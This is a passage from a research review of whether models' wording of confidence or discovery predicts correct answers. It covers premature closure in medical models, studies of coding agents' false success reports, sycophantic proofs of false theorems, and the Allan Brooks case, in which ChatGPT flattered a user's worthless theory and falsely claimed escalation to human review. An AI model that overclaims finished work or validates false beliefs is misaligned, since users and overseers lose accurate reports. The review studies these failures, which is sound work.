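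| Model and word | Right traces | Wrong traces | Right ÷ wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-32B, "Therefore" | 4.1% | 1.6% | 2.6 |
| R1-32B, "Wait" | 15.4% | 25.8% | 0.6 |
| R1-32B, "Alternatively" | 3.7% | 9.0% | 0.4 |
| R1-32B, "The" | 5.0% | 3.1% | 1.6 |
| QwQ-32B, "Therefore" | 7.6% | 3.6% | 2.1 |
| QwQ-32B, "Alternatively" | 7.8% | 17.8% | 0.4 |
| QwQ-32B, "The" | 5.5% | 8.5% | 0.6 |

"Wait" has the largest gap in percentage points because it is very common. In relative terms, though, "Therefore" separates right traces from wrong ones about as well as "Alternatively" does. "Therefore" is an exception to the general advantage of doubtful words, but it introduces a conclusion and doesn't express confidence or excitement. It may be more common in right traces because those traces reach conclusions.

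The same word can also be linked to correct answers in one model and wrong answers in another. "The" was more common in R1-32B's right traces and in QwQ-32B's wrong ones. But three sizes of the R1 model with the same kind of training produced very similar lists of predictive words. The link between a word and correctness therefore seems to depend more on how developers train a model than on its size.

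The researchers then prevented the models from using some of these words and measured average accuracy on three tests.

| Model | No words blocked | Words linked to right answers blocked | Words linked to wrong answers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-32B | 81.0% | 80.2% | 77.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 74.7% | 73.2% | 70.1% |
| s1.1-32B | 70.2% | 74.9% | 71.2% |

In the two models with extensive training, blocking the words linked to errors did more harm than blocking those linked to success. Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" can therefore help the model even though they are a bad sign for a reader. Blocking either group improved the model trained on 1,000 examples, perhaps because it had copied the words without learning when to use them.

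What a model does after expressing doubt may matter more than the words it uses. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) labelled the steps in 500 traces from five open models by function, such as exploring, calculating or verifying. Traces were more likely to end correctly when the model followed exploration by monitoring its progress or analysing the problem again. Explicit checks near the beginning and end were also associated with correct answers.

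### Explanations and final answers

Most readers see a model's answer without its full trace, so the wording of the answer matters more to them. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* covers newer models than most of this research, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The models labelled remarks by teachers and briefly explained each label. Explanations of wrong labels were about five times as likely as those of correct labels to rely on hedges such as "might" and "could". A program given only the words of an explanation correctly predicted 81% of the time whether the label was right.

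The paper concludes that high certainty is a reliable sign of accuracy, but it measured the absence of hedges and didn't count certainty markers. The program also learned task-specific vocabulary, such as "verbatim", which was a good sign when a model had labelled a remark as a repetition of what a student said. Causal words such as "because" were more common with right labels but still rare, at 0.18 per 100 words compared with 0.12 for wrong labels. Most of the explanations were probably too short to contain one.

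If a phrase had a stable meaning for a given model, a reader could learn it from experience, even if the model used it differently from people. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested this with both hedges and certainty markers. They defined a phrase's "marker confidence" as the accuracy of the answers that contain it:

marker confidence = right answers containing the phrase ÷ all answers containing the phrase

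If the phrase "fairly certain" appears in 200 of a model's answers and 150 of them are right, its marker confidence is 75%, whatever the phrase suggests to a person. The researchers calculated these values for seven models on seven datasets, covering subjects such as law, medicine and maths. They then checked how well the values predicted accuracy on new questions.

On new questions from the same dataset, the predictions were off by an average of 8.2 percentage points. On questions from a different dataset, they were off by 17.7 points, slightly worse than the 16.6 points for asking the models for a percentage. The order of the phrases also changed between datasets. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the order never changed, averaged 0.21 and reached only 0.37 for the best model.

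Marker confidence mostly followed a model's overall accuracy on the dataset. If a model writes "fairly certain" in almost every answer, the phrase's marker confidence will be about 90% on a dataset where the model gets 90% right, and about 60% where it gets 60% right. The phrase then reflects the dataset's difficulty but doesn't help predict whether a particular answer is correct. More accurate models were more consistent, but even the best, such as GPT-4o, varied considerably. All seven models are now old.

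Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, asked a related question about 13 mostly newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They compared phrases with a model's consistency, not its accuracy. For each sentence in an answer, they generated more answers to the same question and counted how many contradicted it:

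internal confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers ÷ all additional answers)

A model that repeats the same mistake every time would score 1, so the score measures whether a phrase matches the model's certainty, not whether the answer is right.

The level of confidence behind a phrase again varied between datasets, and different phrases often had similar levels. The order of the phrases by confidence appeared much more stable, with rank correlations of at least 0.68 for most models. But Liu and Cohan had counted "no hedge" as a phrase, and when they removed it, most of the correlations they report fell sharply.

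| Model | Rank correlation with "no hedge" | Rank correlation without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |

For most of these models, the presence of a hedge is therefore a more dependable signal than its wording. Liu and Cohan also suggest that models may use high-confidence phrases automatically, whatever their actual confidence, while low-confidence phrases reflect more genuine doubt. This would be another reason, besides their rarity, that doubtful words are better signals.

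### "Aha", "eureka" and exclamation marks

No published study appears to have measured separately whether models' answers are right more often when they contain "aha", "eureka" or exclamation marks. The "aha moment" studies in the previous section looked for changes in the reasoning instead.

Research on tone usually combines exclamation marks with other features. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) uses a "cold" style, produced by having a model rewrite answers without exclamation marks, emotional language, encouragement or reassurance. Any of these features could explain a difference in reliability between the warm and cold versions.

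Word counts like those of Vanhoyweghen and colleagues could cover "aha", but their minimum of 300 traces would exclude any discovery marker that a model seldom uses. The word closest to "aha" in the results from Ozaki and colleagues is "yes", which had the second-largest positive link to confidence of any single word in R1 Qwen but no weight in the regression for accuracy. A model can also write "yes" for many reasons besides having found something.

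Because these expressions are rare, a direct study would need a large sample. If 1% of a model's answers contained "Aha", researchers would need 10,000 answers to get 100 examples, and their estimate of how accurate such answers are could still be off by about 10 percentage points either way. Comparing answers to the same question would require many more answers.

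## Does announcing a solution make a model stop checking?

Writing "Found it!" could help cause an error, besides predicting one, if it makes a model less likely to test its explanation. Doctors have long studied a similar failure called premature closure, in which a clinician reaches a diagnosis and stops considering others. Language models tend to keep their early answers, and agents often report success that their own records don't support. But this evidence is about answers and claims of completion, and doesn't isolate the effect of announcing a discovery.

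### Premature closure in medicine

*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber et al., 2005) reviewed 100 diagnostic errors found through autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety of the cases involved injury, including 33 deaths. Faulty thinking contributed to 74% of the errors. The most common single cause was premature closure, which means no longer considering alternatives once a diagnosis has been reached. Inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

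The study covered only errors, so it can't show how well premature closure predicts them. Doctors may stop considering alternatives just as early when their first diagnosis is right. The reviewers also knew that each case was an error, which may have made stopping early look worse than it did at the time.

*Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested the process experimentally. The researchers gave 58 medical students 12 written cases, some with a prominent but misleading detail. One patient with liver cirrhosis, for example, had once had surgery for prostate cancer. The researchers used reading speed to test two explanations of the detail's effect. Students should read more slowly if it made rival diagnoses compete, and faster if it made them settle on a diagnosis early.

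When the misleading detail came at the beginning, students read faster, at 0.44 seconds per word compared with 0.49 without it. Their average accuracy fell from 0.27 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the detail came at the end, accuracy fell to 0.17, but reading speed didn't reliably change. This is consistent with premature closure, although students might also have read faster because they were only looking for confirmation. They had been told to work quickly and that first impressions are often correct, which probably strengthened the effect.

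### Models that diagnose too early

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. They removed the correct option from 495 multiple-choice medical questions and told the models they could decline to answer. The models still picked an option 53% to 82% of the time, depending on the model and test. On 861 open-ended health questions, the models gave inappropriate answers 21% to 45% of the time. That rate rose to between 73% and 96% when a question left out important context but contained no sign of danger.

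This failure is broader than the one Graber and colleagues described. A model can weigh every option, pick the least bad one, and still count as closing prematurely. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) also points out that a model may express low confidence and answer anyway, because its training favours responding. Premature closure therefore doesn't require confident wording, let alone excitement.

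In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) directly measured when models commit to a diagnosis. They divided 1,050 published case reports into single observations, about 26 per case, and revealed them one at a time. After each observation, a model could wait or give a final diagnosis from a list of ten. Three other models had marked when the evidence first ruled out every diagnosis but the right one, and the researchers kept only cases where all three agreed.

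All nine models often answered at the wrong time, and some waited too long. Early answers became much more common when models could reason before each decision, making up 94.1% to 99.7% of diagnoses in the seven models tested this way. For Qwen3.8-27B, the share of early diagnoses rose from 36.6% to 94.1%, and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 36.8%. The model's written reasoning may have led it to settle on a diagnosis, but the researchers didn't analyse the wording of the traces.

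Feng and colleagues also held back early diagnoses until the evidence was sufficient. Accuracy rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points in cases where models had originally answered too early. The models could evidently use the later evidence, so answering early had caused many of their errors. In a real clinic, nothing marks the point at which the evidence is sufficient, so these gains are a rough upper limit on what better timing could achieve.

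In one case from *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), Kimi K2 Thinking diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia without ordering any laboratory tests. The patient had acute leukaemia, and a blood count would have revealed the abnormal cells.

### Why an announcement might end the search

In ordinary writing, "Found it!" usually introduces an explanation of what someone found. A model that has learned this pattern may therefore follow its own "Found it!" by explaining a supposed bug when it should be testing whether the bug is real. Each further sentence of explanation presupposes that the bug is real, which could make the model even less likely to change course.

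Announcing a solution could instead make a model more likely to check it. Reasoning traces often include a check after an answer, so a model trained on them might learn to write "let me verify" after "Found it!", much as DeepSeek-R1-Zero rechecked its work after its "aha moment" line.

Alternatively, the model may have already settled on an answer by the time it writes the phrase. In that case, the phrase would not cause the model to stop checking, and deleting it would not change whether the model keeps checking. *Reasoning Theater* found that "realizations" tended to follow shifts in a model's internal confidence, which fits this explanation, but the pattern reversed on a second test.

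In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) looked for even earlier signs of the outcome by training a probe to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer to a maths problem would be right. After only four tokens of reasoning, the probe ranked a randomly chosen right attempt above a wrong one 84% of the time (chance is 50%). Much of this could reflect how hard the problem was, since the figure fell to 77% among easy problems alone and 72% among hard ones.

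A probe can predict success before the model has chosen an answer, just as a teacher can often guess which students will solve a problem before any of them has started. David also capped responses at 512 tokens, so the probe may partly have predicted which solutions would fit within that limit.

Confident wording doesn't always reflect a settled state either. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the company's tests of the model, reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. In such cases, the wording may still influence how sure the model becomes. Both explanations could also apply to the same trace, if a model already leans towards an answer and announcing it strengthens that leaning.

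### Early answers tend to stick

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, studied how much a model's first line of reasoning determines its final answer. They sampled 64 traces for each of 60 competition maths problems, treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step, and had the model answer from that step alone. When this early answer was wrong, the accuracy of the full trace was about 40% lower on average (43% on hard problems and 33% on easier ones).

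These figures are only correlations, because an attempt can start and end badly for the same reason. A second experiment comes closer to showing cause. The researchers took a correct solution the model had written, deleted the sentences that directly stated the answer, and put the rest at the start of a new trace. In another version, they also changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. They ended both versions with "Alternatively" and had the model continue from there.

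| Model | Accuracy after the correct version | Accuracy after the altered version | Tokens written after the correct version | Tokens written after the altered version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% | 946 | 1,120 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% | 7,930 | 8,087 |

A changed number misled both models most of the time, even though "Alternatively" was a cue to try something else. They wrote only 18% and 2% more tokens after the altered version, so the error led to little extra work. However, Qwen3-8B ended with a wrong answer in more than a quarter of attempts that began with a correct solution, so its early text didn't fully determine its final answer. On a separate test that Liao and colleagues built from faulty first steps, the accuracy of eight models fell by at most 11.4%.

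*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found a similar mix in a small DeepSeek model. Errors often appeared early and grew through steps that each made sense given the one before, but the model could sometimes recover when it generated a new continuation from the same point.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what models do after they reach an answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems and located every possible answer in each trace. More than 90% of the reflections between consecutive answers left the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2% corrected a wrong answer.

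The 90% figure includes right answers, which a model should keep, so it isn't a rate of failed checks. The effect on accuracy is more informative. The text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Kang and colleagues also trained two models on traces with either one or six candidate answers. The longer traces improved accuracy by about 4 points, and nearly all of that gain came from better first answers.

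These models kept writing after they had an answer, sometimes at length, but rarely changed it. In a reasoning trace, premature closure may therefore look like a series of checks that nearly always pass. Even when a model finds a better answer, it may not adopt it, as Guo and colleagues observed with rebuses.

### False reports of success

Coding agents can check their work by running a test instead of rereading their own reasoning, and they usually finish with a report on what they did. Several studies have compared these reports with records of the agents' actions, counting false or unsupported claims regardless of how excited the wording was.

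*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) sampled reports from real sessions between developers and agents. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested agents on building and improving other agents. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes a test in which models summarised coding work that contained clear failures.

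| Source | How the researchers checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Records of which files the agent had opened | 774 of 1,140 reviews were incomplete; 52.8% of these claimed to be complete and 27.5% didn't mention the gap |
| Yang and colleagues | People compared each claim with the session's earlier records | 37.2% of 435 reports contained at least one false or unsupported claim |
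| *AgentSWE* | Action logs, delivered files and feedback the agent had received | All 9 unsupported reports claimed completion; none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure was contradicted |
| Anthropic | Known failures in the work, such as failing tests | Earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half of the time; Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did so much less |

The rates aren't comparable, because the tasks differ and some were chosen to produce failures. Anthropic used only transcripts in which the original model had misled the user. Smyth and colleagues made their sets of files large and complicated because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims. But they were lenient in counting a file as read if the agent had seen a single line unique to it.

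Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Unread evidence explains most of this, since agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't.

The reported rates are higher still in agents that do research. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites MLR-Bench, a benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), an agent in another study claimed success on all eight of its tasks, but none of the claims passed verification. *Beyond fabrication* cautions that such findings come almost entirely from expert review or a single model judge, without a claim-by-claim comparison against independent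 human labels.

None of this shows that an announcement causes an agent to skip work. In the file reviews, the agent had already skipped reading the files when it wrote its report. But a final report ends the run, so a false one removes the last chance to check.

### A database fix that ran no commands

Yang and colleagues describe a case in which a developer told a coding agent that a program was failing because its database was missing tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables at startup, then announced, "This ensures tables exist before the checkpoint and shadow indexers try to query them." The developer restarted the server and got the same errors.

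The routine read a file of database commands, split it into chunks, and discarded any chunk that began with a comment (a note for human readers). Every chunk began with one, so the routine discarded all the commands and created nothing. The agent discovered this only after the developer challenged its claim. If it had run the routine and listed the tables before reporting, it would have seen that they were still missing.

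The agent had changed the code, and the change was aimed at the right problem, but it treated the presence of the new calls as proof that they worked as intended. Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims and found 56 of this kind. The claims came from cases where a user had objected and the agent had conceded, so they over-represent errors that users notice.

In another session, the agent did run a check, but it was too narrow. The agent tested a rebuilt plugin with a stand-in for the program that would normally load it. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that it "should start normally". The plugin hung as soon as the user tried it with the real program.

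Of the 339 claims, 25 presented an unproven cause as established, and these are the closest to "Now I see the problem." In one case, an app played no sound, and a preliminary assessment suggested that a particular audio stream might not be receiving any data. In its final report, the agent stated as fact that this kind of stream carries no audio, although no test had isolated it as the cause.

Models can often catch such claims when asked. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the records that preceded them, and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. It found 59.7%. With a procedure based on the researchers' list of common errors, it found 87.0%. The agents that wrote the reports were mostly models other than Astra, so this doesn't prove they could have caught their own mistakes, but the records often contained enough information to catch them.

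### An experiment to separate the explanations

The insertion test outlined in the first section could show whether an announcement discourages checking. Researchers would stop traces just after a model reaches a possible answer or fix, including both right and wrong ones. One copy would continue from "Found it!" and another from a neutral sentence of similar length, such as "This is the current result." The model would then continue each copy many times. The effect on revision is the difference between two probabilities:

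effect = P(model revises its answer | trace + "Found it!") − P(model revises its answer | trace + neutral sentence)

If the announcement discourages checking, its effect on checking should be negative, and the model should keep more of its wrong answers. If the model had already settled on its answer, the effect should be close to zero. A positive effect would mean that the announcement prompts the model to check again. Right and wrong answers need separate analysis, because fewer revisions are an improvement when the answer is right.

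Liao and colleagues used a similar design, but they changed the content of the planted step and did not add an announcement of discovery. Kou and colleagues changed only the inserted word, but that word was "Wait," which does not announce a discovery, and their test was inconclusive.

Even an uninformative neutral sentence can change what a model does. Feng and colleagues inserted either repeated evidence or irrelevant text into the same medical cases. Neither added diagnostic information, yet the model's next response differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons. Researchers would therefore need to test several neutral sentences and generate repeated continuations from each to measure random variation.

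An inserted "Found it!" might also read oddly where the model wouldn't have written it. A second version of the experiment could replace announcements that models wrote themselves with neutral sentences. If the announcements reduce checking, models should check more often without them.

Counting phrases such as "let me verify" would be a poor way to measure checking, since most reflection confirms the existing answer. Researchers could instead record whether coding agents run a relevant test before reporting success. This would also require fewer samples. If models corrected 2% of wrong maths answers after a neutral sentence and 1% after "Found it!", a study would need roughly 2,300 continuations of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of agents that run a test would take only about 400 of each.

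## What happens when a model is excited about a user's idea?

Chatbots describe users' ideas as discoveries, as they do their own work, and the user often can't check the claim. In the best-documented case, ChatGPT praised a user's worthless mathematical theory for almost three weeks. Experiments have since measured related failures, such as offering proofs of false theorems and agreeing with mistaken beliefs, but none scores excited wording separately.

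### The Allan Brooks case

Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario, had left high school without graduating. On 6 May 2025, he asked ChatGPT about pi after watching a video on it with his son. In Milton's reconstruction of the conversation, Brooks remarked that mathematics seemed to take "a 2D approach to a 4D world", and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". He then wondered whether numbers might change over time. ChatGPT wrote "You've just pierced the veil" only 36 messages after his first question about pi.

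Brooks asked ChatGPT almost immediately whether he sounded crazy or delusional. It replied, "Not even remotely crazy." When he mentioned his lack of schooling, it brought up Leonardo da Vinci.

By 8 May ChatGPT had told Brooks that the theory was worth patenting. It named the theory "chronoarithmics" and soon claimed that the two of them had broken modern encryption. Brooks was running code that ChatGPT had helped him set up, but he did not know what it did. On 13 May he asked whether ChatGPT was stuck in a role-playing loop. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in Brooks's lawsuit against OpenAI, reproduces the answer, in which ChatGPT denied role-playing and offered as evidence that Brooks had "cracked 1024-bit keys". That supposed result came from the same conversation, so it was part of what Brooks was questioning.

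On 15 May Brooks wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and other institutions. One cryptography expert replied, sent him puzzles to crack with the theory, and then stopped responding. ChatGPT told Brooks that a national security agency was probably watching him. On 19 May he told ChatGPT that his brother thought he was manic. It answered, "This isn't delusion. This is discovery." One reason it gave was that he had asked for peer review, although nobody had reviewed his work.

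The complaint alleges that Brooks made more than 50 such requests for a reality check and that ChatGPT reassured him every time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, ran OpenAI's safety tools on a stretch of more than 200 messages. According to Milton, ChatGPT agreed unwaveringly in 86% of them and flattered Brooks by calling him unique in 91%.

If a model reassures its user whether or not the theory is true, each reassurance has a likelihood ratio of 1. Fifty reassurances also have a combined ratio of 1, so they are no evidence for the theory, though they may feel like a lot.

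Brooks also consulted Google's Gemini twice. The first time, his questions were leading, and Gemini replied that if the theory worked, "This wouldn't just be genius." On 24 May he opened a new Gemini chat and asked a more neutral, hypothetical question. If he had created a mathematical framework that let ChatGPT solve complex knapsack problems (how to pack the most valuable items into a limited space) with unprecedented efficiency, what were the odds that it was wrong? Gemini's reply put the chance of a real discovery at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks passed messages between the two chatbots for half an hour. ChatGPT's replies defended the theory at first and then said it was false.

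Unlike the first Gemini check, the second used a new chat, neutral wording and a direct question about odds, so we can't tell which change mattered most. Gemini correctly estimated that such a discovery was very improbable, but it didn't test the theory.

ChatGPT's confession was no more reliable than its praise. It included a false claim that the conversation had been escalated to OpenAI for human review. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Adler found this claim so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether ChatGPT could do this, and it could not. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the product responds to people in distress. About a week before Brooks asked about pi, OpenAI had promised to fix an update that had made ChatGPT especially flattering.

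Other people report similar experiences. Haber, Ong and colleagues (2026) analysed chat logs from 19 users who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many of the participants came from a support group, so the logs can show how these conversations develop but not how common they are.

### Asking models to prove false theorems

Brooks's theory was too vague to mark line by line as right or wrong. Competition mathematics allows a clearer test because every statement is either true or false. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) took problems from 2025 competitions and had a model alter them into plausible but false statements. For example, one original problem was to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version was to prove that it has none. A former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad reviewed and refined the statements,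 leaving 501.

The researchers asked eleven models to prove false claims. A response counted as sycophantic (going along with the user's mistake) if the model missed the flaw and presented a proof. A panel of five calls to another model classified the responses, and its classifications matched human labels 95% of the time. The test measures whether a model accepts a false claim, regardless of how enthusiastic it sounds.

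The table shows five of the eleven models. The last two columns cover only the 318 problems whose original versions ask for a proof, split by whether the model could solve the original.

| Model | False statements "proved" | Original problems solved | "Proved" when it could solve the original | "Proved" when it couldn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28.5% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.1% | 64.7% | 32.2% | 54.8% |
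| GPT-OSS-120B | 33.5% | 50.4% | 41.1% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.9% | 37.9% | 55.6% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.1% | 48.7% | 57.3% | 70.5% |

These rates limit how strongly a claimed proof can support a statement. Even if GPT-5 claimed a proof for every true statement, it would be only 3.5 times as likely to claim one for a true statement as for a false one (100 ÷ 28.5). If half of the statements a user brings are true, at most 78% of those GPT-5 claims to prove will be true. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the maximum is 59%. Newer, stronger models may do better.

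Most models were much more likely to accept a false statement when they couldn't solve the original problem. This is a problem for anyone who asks a model about a supposed breakthrough, since a real one would presumably be at or beyond the limit of what the model can do.

Petrov and colleagues also asked one of the weaker models, Qwen3-4B, to prove the true opposite of each false statement, and it tried in 97.7% of cases. They conclude that the user's framing determines which side the model argues. They also treat this as evidence that the model isn't sincerely mistaken, but a model with no view of its own would follow both instructions too. Either way, the fact that the model argues for a claim is little evidence of whether the claim is true.

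In another experiment, the researchers edited the conversation so that a model appeared to have invented the false theorem itself. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as before, but the weaker models accepted false theorems more often, by up to 15.6 percentage points. Brooks's conversation was partly like this, since ChatGPT named the theory, proposed uses for it, and then vouched for the results.

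Instructing models to check a statement before trying to prove it cut DeepSeek-V3.1's rate by about 34 percentage points. The same instruction lowered Qwen3-4B's rate from 55.5% to 43.7%, and combining a warning about sycophancy with repeated self-checking lowered it to 32.1%. Choosing the most confident of 16 answers made little difference.

BrokenMath only includes problems up to undergraduate level. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a harder successor, BrokenArXiv, which uses false versions of claims from recent research papers. Models can run computations while they work, and they earn full marks only if they explicitly point out that the statement is false.

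### Long conversations

Spiral-Bench, by the AI researcher Sam Paech, comes closer than a single false theorem can to reproducing how ChatGPT's praise grew over Brooks's three weeks. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, it consists of 30 simulated conversations of 20 turns each. A second model, Kimi-K2, plays a trusting "seeker" who might chase a conspiracy theory or brainstorm wild ideas. The benchmark then scores how safely the tested model handled the seeker, including whether it escalated or reinforced delusions.

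The Decoder reported in 2025 that GPT-5 and o3 scored more than 86 points, while a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4. Models clearly differ, but their ranking depends partly on the character used as the user. *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025) reports that Claude 4 Sonnet did badly on Spiral-Bench but quite well in its own tests, which used different characters. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes another simulation, by researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London, in which Grok and Gemini encouraged a user's delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model were more restrained.

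DelusionEval, a newer test from Stanford, uses real conversations from 18 users. GPT-5.4 showed more delusional behaviour when it was given more of the earlier conversation, and the model's own earlier messages didn't fully explain the increase. This somewhat supports starting a new conversation to check an idea, although the test replays fixed transcripts, so the user can't react to what the model writes.

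### Training a model to be warm

We can't tell from Brooks's case or these simulations whether a model's tone causes its errors. A model might sound enthusiastic because it has already accepted a false claim. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) changed the tone deliberately in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, the Nature version of the warmth study whose "cold" style came up earlier.

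They took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o make each one warmer while keeping its content the same. They then fine-tuned Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama on the rewrites. They tested the original and warm versions of each model on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

The warm versions made more errors on all four sets. The increase was 8.6 percentage points for medicine, 8.4 for misconceptions, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for trivia. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, but the average on plain questions was 7.4.

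The gap depended on what else the user wrote.

| Added to the question | Extra errors in warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| The user is sad | 11.9 |
| The user admires or defers to the model | 5.2 |
| The user states a false belief | 11.0 |
| The user states a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

False beliefs raised error rates in the original models too, so the table shows only the additional harm from warmth training.

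Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average gap to 7.0 points.

In the most useful control, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations, with the responses rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. Fine-tuning in general therefore can't explain the warm models' higher error rates. Using a system prompt to tell models to be warm, without any training, had a similar effect to warm fine-tuning, but it was weaker and less consistent.

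This is good causal evidence about warmth, but excitement is only part of warmth. The training responses contained more empathy, informal language, words such as "we", and validation of the user. Of these, only validation resembles "You've just pierced the veil." A warm answer can also be subdued, as when a model consoles a sad user and then agrees that the Earth is flat. The gap widened when users expressed sadness but did not change significantly when they expressed happiness, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that shared enthusiasm drives the effect.

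Some of the wrong answers sounded excited. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's 2026 summary of the study, published under the same title, a warm model asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina might begin its answer, "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together." But the researchers didn't compare excited answers with calmer ones from the same model. To test this directly, researchers could fine-tune one version of a model on responses that praise ideas as discoveries and another on responses that are kind without such praise, then compare their errors.

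The results also concern models with different training. They show that making a model warmer can make it less accurate, but a given model's warmest answers could still be as reliable as its others.

### Why praise is hard to discount

Evidence on personal advice suggests that users trust a chatbot more when it flatters them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) studied validation, meaning a model's approval of what a user has done. It covered eleven models and 2,405 participants.

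People who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model trusted it more, rated its answers better and were more likely to want to use it again than people who used a less agreeable one. They were also less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. One possible reason is that the sycophantic model's responses mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

These were disputes between people, where the right answer is often debatable, and approving of someone's behaviour differs from announcing a discovery. Still, participants gave higher ratings to advice that left them less inclined to make amends. If people react similarly to praise for their theories, how convincing the praise feels is a poor test of whether the theories deserve it.

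### When the breakthrough is real

Gemini was right about Brooks, but it based its answer on how improbable the discovery was. Anyone reasoning this way would also reject improbable discoveries that turn out to be real, and AI systems produced several of these in autumn 2026.

*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, November 2026) describes a proof, generated by OpenAI's AI, about matrix multiplication, a basic operation on grids of numbers. According to the proof, the number of arithmetic steps needed to multiply two very large n-by-n grids grows as about n^2.25, and no method can do better. Decades of work had brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2, so anyone who judged the claim by expert expectations would have had reason to doubt it.

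Outside researchers re-proved the faster method after OpenAI published it in October. The November paper added a proof that no faster method exists. OpenAI also formalised the exponent in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules.

The other result concerns quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that the pure form of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof the following month, according to Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026). The proof settles half of a Millennium Prize problem, which carries a $1 million reward.

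In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (November 2026) report that the expert committee found OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof relies. A proof checker can confirm that the steps are valid, but people still have to judge what a result means, how much of it is new and who deserves credit.

Both cases had a precise statement and a proof that others could check without trusting the system that wrote it, so nobody needed to consider how excited the models had sounded. Brooks had neither, and ChatGPT was the main source of the evidence that he had broken any encryption.

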